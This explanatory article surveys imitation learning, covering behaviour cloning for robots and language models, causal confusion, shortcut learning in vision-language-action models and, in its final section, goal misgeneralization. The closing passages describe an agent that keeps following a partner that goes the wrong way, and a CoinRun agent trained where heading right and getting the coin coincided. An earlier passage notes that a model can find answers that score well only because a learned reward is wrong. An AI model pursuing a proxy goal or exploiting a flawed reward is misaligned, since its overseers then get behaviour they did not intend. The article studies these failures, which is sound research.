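The chipmaker NVIDIA introduced a newer kind of model, GR00T 2, in November 2026. Its pretraining data included about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation, according to *英伟达的夏天,具身模型公司的冬天?* (易, 2026), an article in a Chinese business magazine. Teleoperation made up only about 5 percent of these hours. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) gives NVIDIA's results on 50 tasks, in which the robot succeeded 71 percent of the time with one demonstration of each task and 95 percent with five.

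Some users then add reinforcement learning. Docca reports that the company MicroAGI used it to teach a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables, with the arm practicing in a simulator. NVIDIA has also released software for this kind of training.

General-purpose models can now control robots too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 percent on a robot benchmark, but 易 reports that it took 18.56 seconds per decision. A fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about an eighth of a second.

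### Recordings are enough

A web page contains its author's words, but not the author's goal or a score for how well they achieved it. Cloning doesn't need a goal, a score, a simulator or a live expert, so developers can use recordings that people made for other reasons.

The lack of a simulator helps explain why developers use cloning for towel-folding, but not why they use it for text. As Viano and colleagues point out, the dynamics of writing are fully known, because the next state is the old text plus one token.

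When a language model is trained by cloning text, it can predict every token of a recorded page in parallel, because the correct earlier tokens are already there. A method that learns from the model's own answers is slower because it first has to generate them one token at a time.

Developers also use plain cloning because a live expert is expensive, and they do move away from it when an expert becomes cheap. A small language model often learns from a larger one, which can answer queries at any hour. In *on-policy distillation*, the small model writes some text and the large one shows what it would have written at each point. This is much like DAgger, except that the expert is a program instead of a human.

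Cloning is also ordinary supervised learning, so developers can use familiar software and watch the prediction error fall. But training can still fail without warning. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ in two ways on the same recordings. With training limited to small add-on parts amounting to 0.07 percent of the model's weights, the robot succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. With the whole action expert trained, it succeeded in 130 of 200. In a trial of the add-on method, the training error had levelled off as though learning was complete. The add-on parts probably needed different settings, since a tenfold higher learning rate raised one model from 0 to 5 successes in ten attempts.

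### How far more demonstrations go

Cowling's main experiment tested how many demonstrations a robot needs to learn a task by cloning. A cheap robot arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball into a basket while ignoring two red ones. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of this task, and the table lists their success rates.

| Policy | Earlier training on robot data | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
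|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | None | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, whole action expert trained | Many robots | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | Recordings shared by hobbyists and researchers | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, with idle starts removed | None | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Pretraining on many robots helped a lot when there were few demonstrations of the task itself. ACT caught up by 100 demonstrations, and its lead after that could be due to chance. At 17 seconds each, 100 demonstrations take less than half an hour to record, so someone who needs a robot for only one fixed task may not need a large pretrained model.

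$\pi_{0.5}$ may not have reached its limit when its performance levelled off. Cowling kept the length of training fixed, so a model with 200 demonstrations was trained on each moment about one-seventeenth as often as a model with 12.

Each recording also began with a pause, typically about three seconds, that nobody wanted the robots to learn. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut out the pause, it failed to start in 15 of 150. At 30 images per second, a 2.8-second pause pairs the starting position with the command to stay still 84 times. A policy that copies this command remains in the starting position, where the recorded command is again usually to stay still. A learner that had inferred that the operator wanted the ball in the basket would have had no reason to copy the pause. But ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ also learned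 by cloning from the full recordings and always started, so cloning does not inevitably cause this failure.

Varied recordings seem to help more than repeated ones. Cowling cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that success in new settings depended more on the number of training environments and objects than on the number of demonstrations in each. This makes sense if the main danger is an unfamiliar situation, since one recording from each of a hundred kitchens shows far more of the places a sink might be than a hundred recordings from one kitchen.

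Human video is a cheap source of such variety. NVIDIA found that increasing the human video in training from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average task completion of an earlier model, GR00T N1.7. With GR00T 2, more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50 to 70 percent.

These results explain why developers keep collecting recordings. They don't show that cloning makes the best use of those recordings, because the experiments compare cloned policies only with each other, not with policies trained by inferring goals from the same recordings.

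### Predicting people who have goals

People whose recordings are pooled want different things, so a single reward function fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. A cloned policy can instead learn to infer from the situation what kind of demonstrator it is predicting. Some people therefore argue that a model trained to predict many people must pick up something of their goals.

The argument is sound for an ideal predictor. Suppose each demonstrator has a goal $g$, and the learner sees everything the demonstrator has done so far. The best possible prediction of the next action $a$ in state $s$ is then

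$$P(a \mid \text{past}) = \sum_g P(a \mid s, g)\,P(g \mid \text{past}).$$

The last factor is the result of inverse planning. In the corridor with a goal at each end, the demonstrator steps towards their goal 88 percent of the time. The first step has a 50 percent chance of being to the left. After one step left, the chance of another is 79 percent, and after two it is 87 percent. A cloned policy that predicts these probabilities correctly behaves as if it were inferring the goal, although nobody gave it a list of goals or a formula for planning.

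A policy that receives only the demonstrator's current position cannot infer the goal, because the evidence for it is in the earlier steps. Language models have an advantage because their input is the whole text so far.

However, a real network only approximates the ideal predictor. It may do well in training by learning common sequences of actions, without learning anything that would help it pursue the same goal in a new place. Even the ideal predictor can't tell whether the goal is the sink or the window if the two coincide in every recording. It also copies unskilled demonstrators as faithfully as skilled ones. If half of the recorded programmers make a certain mistake, a perfect clone that can't distinguish them from the other half will make it half the time. Reinforcement learning can then make the mistake less frequent, if there is a way to detect it.

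### When many answers are correct

A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions, which differ in method, wording and punctuation. Any of them would satisfy the person who asked, but a clone is trained to match how often the demonstrator would write each one. Joshi and colleagues argue that modelling what makes a solution correct may be far easier than modelling how particular students write.

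Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each. A demonstrator who is always right might choose evenly among all the correct answers to a question or only some of them. There are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ ways to do this for one question and about $10^{301}$ for all 100. A single rule about which answers are correct is compatible with all of these demonstrators.

The usual guarantee for cloning depends on the logarithm of the number of possible demonstrators. The version that Joshi and colleagues use would need more than 40 demonstrations per question to guarantee anything. It therefore provides no guarantee for questions that no demonstration covers, which matter most.

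One could instead give the learner a few possible rules for which answers are correct and choose between them by maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail with only two rules, however many demonstrations there are. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them and a false rule accepts ten, with only one answer acceptable under both. The learner assumes that the demonstrator picks evenly among the correct answers, but the demonstrator always gives the shared one. Under the false rule, this answer has a probability of 1/10, compared with 1/11 under the true rule. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, and each further demonstration favors it more. If the learner then picks evenly among the false rule's ten answers, it is right 10 percent of the time.

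Allowing for demonstrators with favorite answers would solve this example, but the learner could then match the recorded answers perfectly under either rule. It therefore couldn't use likelihood to choose between the rules when a new question comes up.

Joshi and colleagues propose a method that avoids both problems:

1. Give every possible rule the same weight.
2. Answer each new question with the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight.
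3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and discard every rule that counts it as wrong.
4. Double the weight of each remaining rule that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

The learner never finds out whether its own answers were right. It still makes few mistakes, because the total weight never rises. The rules that double in step 4 accept the demonstrator's answer but not the learner's, while the rules discarded in step 3 include all those that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstrator's. The second group weighs at least as much as the first, since the learner chose the answer with the most support. Meanwhile, the weight of the true rule doubles with every mistake. If there are $N$ rules to begin with and the learner has made $M$ mistakes, then

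$$2^M \le N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 N.$$

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Without step 4, it could make nearly half a million in the worst case.

In the example with 20 answers, the learner gives the answer that both rules accept and is right every time, though it may never discover which rule is true. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover the reward, which is more than the task requires. A learner unsure whether a cup belonged in the sink or under the window would put it in the sink under the window. If someone moved the sink, the learner might guess wrong once, and the next demonstration would show it where the cup belonged.

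These proofs show that maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrator's answers does not by itself guarantee correct answers to new questions, so any ability to answer them correctly must come from how the network generalizes. The proofs do not show that cloned language models answer badly, since a large network that had seen the same answer a thousand times would repeat it.

### A learner too small to copy its teacher

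The new method is hard to use with large models. It treats a whole answer as one action, so it has to search all possible answers for the one with the most support. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. The method also has to keep a weight for every possible rule, and a network with billions of parameters can represent far too many rules to list.

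Viano and colleagues break the search into single steps by learning the value of each action, meaning the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. For example, the next token in a half-written proof has a high value if the expert could still finish the proof correctly after it. Their method, OVI, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in the same situations. It then looks for a value function that scores the expert's actions as far above the learner's as possible, and makes the learner more likely to take actions with high values.

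A network may be able to represent values even if it is too small to represent the expert's policy. Viano's team tested this on four simple control tasks. The experts were networks with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as large as the expert but got worse as learners shrank. OVI did best across all sizes and still performed well with only two units per layer.

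OVI works only if the learner can query the expert. Suppose two doors are equally good, but the expert always takes the left one. A learner that has the correct values for both doors will take the right one half the time and enter a room that no recording shows. Its values may not be enough to choose the right action there. Viano and colleagues prove that, in a task with just two steps, a large class of methods that choose actions by value lose a fixed amount of reward this way, even with unlimited recordings. A cloned policy would keep taking the left door.

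A learner that knows the reward also needs to know what its actions do. It may know which rooms contain a prize and still not know which doors lead to them. Joshi's method avoids this problem because it handles a single decision, or a task like writing, where the effect of every action is known.

### Inferring rewards for language models

Researchers have tried to train language models with methods related to inverse reinforcement learning. These methods typically alternate between looking for a reward that separates the demonstrator's answers from the model's and training the model to score better under that reward. The attempts that Viano and colleagues cite include *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2024), which lets a language model backtrack while it writes, and *Escaping the verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2026), which is about learning to reason from demonstrations when no program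 can check the answers.

There are often easier ways to get a reward than learning it from demonstrations. If a program can run the code or check the proof, nobody needs to infer the demonstrator's goal. Otherwise, people can often say which of two answers is better, and these comparisons give direct evidence about answers that no expert would write. Inverse reinforcement learning is most useful where good answers exist but judgments of bad ones are expensive, as in specialized professional work. Even there, the model has to generate new answers every time the reward changes, and it may find answers that score well only because the learned reward is wrong.

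OVI's search is less demanding, but Viano and colleagues tested it only on small control problems. They leave open whether it would help when a large language model teaches a smaller one.

### Predicting the next state before the action

Some designs keep the convenience of cloning but add an intermediate goal. In a *predictive inverse dynamics* model, one part predicts the situation a little later, and the other predicts which action leads there from the present situation.

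Suppose half the players in a game go left around a pillar and half go right. Someone who knows only that a player is in front of the pillar cannot predict which way the joystick will move. If they also know that the player will be to the left of the pillar a second later, they can predict it almost exactly. The second part of the model therefore solves an easier problem than an ordinary clone does and can learn from fewer examples. The uncertainty moves to the first part, which has to predict a plausible future, and any error there will carry over to the second.

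Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) showed in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* that the predictive method does better if its errors in predicted states are small enough, and that its advantage grows if the learner has extra data. In two-dimensional navigation tasks, ordinary cloning needed three times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* also describes a test in the video game Bleeding Edge, where the models' only input was the screen image. With 15 demonstrations, the predictive model succeeded 85 percent of the time, while ordinary cloning levelled off at around 60 percent.

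Microsoft presents this as a step from copying towards understanding intent, but in psychologists' terms it is closer to emulating a series of results. The model learns which state usually comes next and need not represent why the player wanted to reach it. If the players it learned from usually took a detour round a box, its predictions would still include the detour.

World-action models, including GR00T 2, apply a similar idea to robots by learning to predict both future images and actions. This makes human video much more useful, because a video of someone folding a towel shows what happens to the towel, even though it contains no motor commands for a robot to clone. *Ego4WAM* (2026) has a typical design, with one branch of the network for video and another for actions, so recordings without actions can still train the video branch.

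Human hands and robot grippers also move differently, so a robot that learns from human video has to reproduce what happened to the objects using its own movements. In one of NVIDIA's tests, a robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it after seeing only human demonstrations of the task. It succeeded 65 percent of the time, but it needed separate recordings of its own movements to learn how to control its body.

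Only some models use predictions of the future to choose the robot's actions. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes LaWAM, which predicts a compressed version of a future view and uses it as a subgoal when choosing an action. Fast-WAM skips predicting future video when the robot is working, according to *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026). Predicting video can therefore help Fast-WAM only by improving what the network learns during training.

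Another model in the survey, WATCH, trains on pairs of human demonstrations of the same task, using one to predict what happens in the other. This could train the network to keep what the two have in common, such as the towel ending up folded, and discard differences in how each person moved. But two demonstrations in the same kitchen would also share the window above the sink, and this training would not teach the network to discard it.

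## Robots that take their task from the camera view

Nothing in its training teaches a cloned policy to ignore a window that appears in every recording, and the policy may come to depend on it. This is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on an input that correlates with the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. Robots now do this with camera angles and backgrounds, but the best-known example involves a car's brake light.

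### Braking because the light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies trained to copy the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever someone presses the brake. The other gets the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both learn to predict the recorded actions well, but only the policy without the dashboard drives well. The other learns to brake when the light is on, and because the light comes on only after someone brakes, that policy never starts braking.

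A simple calculation shows why the extra input lowers the training error. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures per second and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on gets only two of each minute's 600 pictures wrong: the one just before the driver presses the brake and the one just before the driver lets go. A policy that watches for pedestrians will stop for people, which the first policy won't, but if it misjudges one picture in a hundred, it makes six errors a minute, three times as many.

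Testing the policy on new recordings of the same driver would not reveal the mistake, because the light comes on when the driver brakes in those recordings too. The correlation breaks only when the policy drives, because its own actions then determine when the light comes on. Unlike the small errors that take a cloned policy off course, this mistake can cause a crash on a familiar road.

De Haan's team deliberately produced the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. With the same network and the same demonstrations, policies that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies that didn't, or never did as well. In Pong, the policies that received it predicted held-out demonstrations better but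 collected less reward.

Inputs that a driver would want can do the same harm. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared policies with and without access to the car's recent positions. The policy with access predicted the demonstrator's actions better, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

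### Finding out which inputs matter

The recordings alone often cannot show which inputs caused the demonstrator's actions, so de Haan and colleagues let the learner experiment. They train a single network while randomly hiding some of its inputs, so that it contains a separate policy for every subset of inputs. With 30 inputs, that makes about a billion policies. The learner then narrows them down in one of two ways:

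- It tries some of the policies in the task and uses the total reward from each attempt to estimate how much each input helps or hurts.
- It collects situations in which the policies disagree most and asks the demonstrator what to do in them.

Trying policies out worked well in the two control tasks. It identified the right inputs, and after a few dozen attempts the resulting policy did nearly as well as one that had never had the extra input. It also worked in the Atari games. Asking the demonstrator helped in the control tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it did not help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect substitute for a good score.

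The more successful method therefore needs a score for each attempt, and a developer who can supply one has already stated much of the goal the demonstrations were meant to convey. It also needs inputs it can hide one at a time. Camera images are not already divided into parts such as "pedestrian" and "brake light", so for the games the researchers first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state of a run instead of using scores or questions, but they tested this only on two small control systems.

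Learning a reward instead of copying actions does not avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers learned reward functions from people's choices between pairs of attempts. These reward functions were also causally confused, even when learned from many choices.

### Two tasks, two cameras

A vision-language-action model is supposed to take its task from the written instruction. But suppose one camera made all the recordings of "put the cup on the left" and another made all the recordings of "put the cup on the right". A policy can then identify the task from the camera view and predict every recorded movement without using the instruction. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a policy relies on a feature that predicts the right action in training but should not determine it.

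Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, define the problem precisely. Let $T$ be the task that the instruction names and $Z$ a visual cue that should not matter, such as the camera angle. The two are confounded if they are statistically dependent in the training data, so that knowing one tells you something about the other:

$$I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0.$$

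If training contains only the pairs $(T_A, Z_A)$ and $(T_B, Z_B)$, the *crossed test* uses the other two, $(T_A, Z_B)$ and $(T_B, Z_A)$. A robot that gets instruction A with view B should do task A. If it attempts task B, it has followed the view. The *shortcut rate* is the share of crossed attempts in which the robot follows the view.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two models on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, without giving them instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69 percent of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ 52 percent, compared with 97 percent for both with instructions. In the one group of tasks that all share a scene, both fell to about 10 percent, because the scene no longer showed which task to do. When the researchers asked for other tasks that were possible in familiar scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$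 did what they asked 13 percent of the time and carried out the scene's original task 61 percent of the time.

The way people build large robot datasets makes such confounds likely. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million recordings from many separate collections. Each collection typically has its own rooms, cameras and tasks, and only 165 of about 182,000 different tasks occurred in more than one. In a simulator, three models trained on this data were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection. All three kept picking up a can of Coke, a task from another.

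Xing and colleagues measure how closely view and task go together on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large collections that have no views or tasks in common, the value is

$$\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of views and of tasks within each collection, in bits. With one view and one task per collection, $C$ is 0 and the value is 1. With four equally common views and four equally common tasks in each, combined freely, $C$ is 8 and the value drops to a third. The view still reveals which collection a recording belongs to, but not which of the four tasks the robot should do, so the network has to use the instruction.

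Training data has to combine tasks and camera views freely. Xing's team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own camera angle, which made the view a better predictor of the task. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small model, then fell to zero when a task was paired with another task's view.

They also trained a real robot arm with $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, on two objects, each recorded from its own camera. The arm succeeded in 20 percent of crossed trials. When they added recordings of a third object from both cameras, success rose to 75 percent, with no sign of the shortcut. The robot still had not seen either original object from the other camera. A policy that used the instruction only for the third object would have fitted the recordings equally well, so the improvement depended on how the network generalized.

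### The same recordings, different robots

If the recordings don't determine which rule a network learns, two networks trained on the same recordings may learn different ones. Gerigk and colleagues tested this by training seven models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own angle. They repeated the experiment with small, medium and large differences between the angles. SmolVLA never took its task from the camera view. When the angles were furthest apart, two much larger models did so in nearly all crossed attempts: $\pi_0$ in 99 percent and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 100 percent.

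To find out why, the researchers replaced SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language network with others, which generally made the robot worse. The replacement with the best average score on general vision-language benchmarks produced a robot that had a high shortcut rate and rarely succeeded, so choosing the strongest general model does not guarantee a robot that follows instructions.

A robot with a low shortcut rate can still fail at the task in some other way. SmolVLA completed the instructed task in only 10 percent of crossed attempts at the largest difference in angle.

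Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to predict the shortcut rate without running the robot. Let $h$ be the network's internal state just before it produces a movement. For a crossed pair $x$, let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average internal state in training for the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for the same view. The *action margin* is

$$m(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

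If $h(x)$ is 3 units from the task average and 1 unit from the view average, and the averages are 4 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the network treats the situation more like the task that goes with the view.

Across the 21 combinations of model and camera difference, those with a higher margin tended to have a higher shortcut rate (rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.83). Leaving ties aside, the combination with the higher margin also had the higher shortcut rate in about 11 of every 12 pairs. A developer can calculate the margin by pairing the first image of each training recording with the other task's instruction. But all 21 combinations used the same two tasks, and five of the seven models were versions of SmolVLA, so the margin may predict the shortcut rate less well for other tasks and models.

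The researchers then blocked parts of the network's attention to find where the shortcut came from. In the early layers, the camera image consistently moved the internal state towards the task associated with that view. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to move it back. In the models that followed the view, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

### Making the view an unreliable guide

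Gerigk and colleagues propose a remedy called *task scrubbing*, which trains the network to make that correction. In this form of adversarial training, an extra classifier learns to predict the task from the network's visual features, while the visual part of the network learns to make those predictions fail. The table gives success and shortcut rates without and with scrubbing when the camera angles were furthest apart, averaged over three training runs.

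| Model | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| $\pi_0$ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing leaves information about the task in the visual features, and simple classifiers that the researchers trained afterwards could still recover it. But the features kept changing during training, so the instruction was a more stable signal of the task. Directly penalizing attention to the image worked less well. By the researchers' measure, it gave the instruction over 90 percent of the influence, but $\pi_0$ still followed the view in 68 percent of crossed attempts.

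In another simulator, the background color revealed the task. Scrubbing raised $\pi_0$'s crossed success from 0 to 62 percent and cut its shortcut rate from 100 percent to 0. In a further test, a real two-armed robot had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup's color and a towel in the background both indicated the side. The version of SmolVLA with the older network followed these cues in all 40 crossed trials. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40. The real-robot results come from only one trained model per condition, and results can vary a lot between training runs. In LIBERO, for example, one of $\pi_{0.5}$'s three runs still followed the view about 90 percent of the time after scrubbing.

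### When a word becomes the shortcut

A robot can rely heavily on the instruction and still misuse it. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three models on a choice between two objects, one above the other. The instruction identified the object to grasp by its position or its color. Every word, object and position had occurred in training, but the test combined them in new ways. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot grasped the right object.

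| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 was wrong for both colors, which means that the color word affected its choice. A robot that always took the top object would have been right every time for one color and never for the other. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the robot moved down even when the red object was at the top. Being-H0.5 came closer to ignoring the instruction, often taking the upper object regardless of the wording.

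Xu and colleagues also found a modern version of the brake light problem. In their training recordings, a food order always started with two burgers on the table. The demonstrator packed one and then the fries, so whenever one burger was left on the table, the fries came next. When a test started with one burger, the robots skipped it and went straight for the fries. They treated the single burger, which in training had always been an effect of packing the other, as proof that they had already packed one.

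Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two kinds of shortcut by changing either the object's position or the instruction. When they asked for a different object in a familiar scene, three models, including SmolVLA, still went to where the scene's original object had been. $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and a related model responded to the new instruction, but mostly went to where the named object had been in training rather than to its new position. In Gerigk's experiment, SmolVLA had resisted the camera angle while $\pi_{0.5}$ had followed it, so resistance to one cue is weak evidence of resistance to another.

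In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction affects movement by two routes. One goes through the image and helps find the named object, and the other goes directly from the words to the movement. When Zhang's team swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, the robot reached the right object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route hardly mattered, and the robot reached the right one in 199 of 200 attempts.

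Strengthening the instruction is therefore only a partial remedy. Fang and colleagues compare the movements a model predicts with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference. At best, this raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on their new requests from 13 to 22 percent. But it strengthens both the direct route and the route through the image. Zhang and colleagues instead strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one, which raised success with moved objects from 17 to 41 percent without retraining.

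### What the remedies cost

More recordings of the same kind cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the camera view, just as more demonstrations in the same kitchen could not separate the sink from the window.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot that put objects into containers. In the demonstrations, the robot's wrist camera moves close to the object being picked up, so the object that fills the view is almost always the right one. The researchers trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 125 to 1,000 demonstrations, then placed a different object near the camera. Using eight times as many demonstrations raised task success from 30 to 48 percent but reduced grasps of the wrong object only from 74 to 66 percent.

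The remedies below change what the recordings or the training can teach. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Remedy | Test | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a third object from both cameras | Xing and colleagues, real robot | Crossed success 20% → 75% | New recordings |
| Generate each scene from the other camera's angle | Xing and colleagues, real robot | Crossed success 20% → 55% | Computing time and imperfect images |
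| Edit distractors into the wrist view | Liu and colleagues, real robot | Wrong object 68% → 36% | Each edit must leave the recorded movement correct |
| Remove the wrist camera | Liu and colleagues, real robot | Wrong object 68% → 12%, task success 42% → 26% | Lost information |
| Adversarial training | Gerigk and colleagues, $\pi_0$ in LIBERO | Crossed success 0% → 48% | Task labels and tuning |

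Recording every task from every viewpoint is the most direct solution, but ten tasks and ten viewpoints make 100 combinations, and adding ten backgrounds makes 1,000. The result with the third object in Xing's experiment suggests that developers may need to record only some of these combinations. Varied data also makes further recordings more useful. Liu and colleagues combined the edited images with more detailed instructions and relabeled pieces of failed attempts. With this training, increasing the demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised success from 48 to 96 percent and reduced grasps of the wrong object from 38 to 14 percent.

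Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that generated images take less effort to collect than new recordings, but that too many of them can make training unstable or lower performance. Finding the right mixture by trial and error takes a lot of computing time, because training $\pi_0$ once on their 200 recordings took about 50 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. They therefore choose the mixture by analyzing the images before training.

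Removing an input works for a dashboard light, which a driver can do without, but a wrist camera also shows the robot what it is about to grasp. Without the camera, Liu's robot was distracted less often. But when the researchers asked for a different object, the robot picked the right one only 48 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent before.

Developers can also teach a network in advance which visual changes to ignore. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train the network on copies of recordings with altered viewpoints and backgrounds. In a crossed test, success rose from 0 to 58 percent. This method requires a large collection of altered recordings, and someone has to choose the alterations.

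Task scrubbing doesn't require anyone to name the visual cue, because the classifier uses whatever reveals the task. But Gerigk and colleagues had to set the scrubbing strength separately for each model by checking its success on crossed pairs. They have no reliable way to set it from the trained pairs alone, so a developer still has to know which cue to cross.

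## An agent that follows its demonstrator instead of the goal

The demonstrator can also be a confounded feature. If a demonstrator is always right, a learner that follows them does as well as one that pursues the goal, and nobody can tell the two learners apart until the demonstrator makes a mistake. Researchers at DeepMind found this problem in an agent they had trained to learn from others.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the agent with a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed it, repeatedly incurring penalties, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

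### Spheres in a secret order

The agent came from a study of social learning, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built simulated landscapes with bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four colored spheres. A player earns points by visiting the spheres in a particular circular order, in either direction. The order is chosen at random for each task and hidden from the agent. The first sphere visited always earns 1 point. After that, the player gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one.

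With five spheres there are 12 possible circuits, so guessing rarely works. An agent that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing, so the researchers added an expert, a program that knew the order and led the way. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning and gave it points only for its own visits, never for staying close to the expert. The expert disappeared and reappeared at random, so the agent had to remember the route. The researchers also trained the network to predict the expert's position. Without this extra task, the agent learned nothing from the expert.

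The trained agent could repeat a new route after watching it once, even when the demonstrator was a human player. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit it completed went in the direction the expert had shown, although the opposite direction earned the same reward. The agent may have remembered either the path or the order of the colors. The researchers suggest moving the spheres just as the expert leaves to test which one it remembered.

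### Why the penalties changed nothing

Shah and colleagues tested the agent with five spheres and a partner that always chose a wrong sphere next. The agent receives its latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the partner's errors. A penalty at the second sphere rules out six of the 12 possible circuits and shows that the partner is not an expert.

The network's weights did not change after training, so a penalty could affect its behavior only if training had taught it to respond to penalties. The expert had never led it to a wrong sphere in training, so it had never gained a point by not following a partner. Most of its penalties in training probably came from losing the expert or forgetting the route, and following more closely would have prevented both.

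The training schedule also kept following worthwhile. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), measures how much the agent gains from the expert as

$$\frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}.$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and the $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half, or not at all. An agent that can only follow gets 0.75, because it earns full points when the expert stays, half when the expert leaves midway, and none alone. An agent that also remembers the route gets 1, and one that scores the same with or without the expert gets 0.

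In a small empty world with four spheres, the agent learned first to follow the expert, then to remember, and finally to test orders of visiting the spheres for itself. It then covered the circuit more efficiently than the expert. In the full training, a program adjusted the difficulty to keep the measure between 0.75 and 0.85. This prevented the agent from becoming independent, though independence might have helped it recover from a bad partner.

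The researchers themselves had noticed that their agent kept following when the expert switched to a wrong route halfway through, and repeated a wrong route after the partner had gone. They proposed training it with varied partners, including clumsy ones and ones with other goals, so that it would learn whom to follow.

Shah and colleagues later wrote in *more examples of goal misgeneralization* that this case showed the effect without being designed to, unlike most of their other examples. It therefore shows that the problem can arise by accident, but not how often it does.

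### A coin at the end of every level

The video game CoinRun is a simpler case. A character starts at the left of each level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin, which is the only source of reward. The game's designers wanted to test whether agents could cope with new levels, and they put the coin at the far right of every level (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward.

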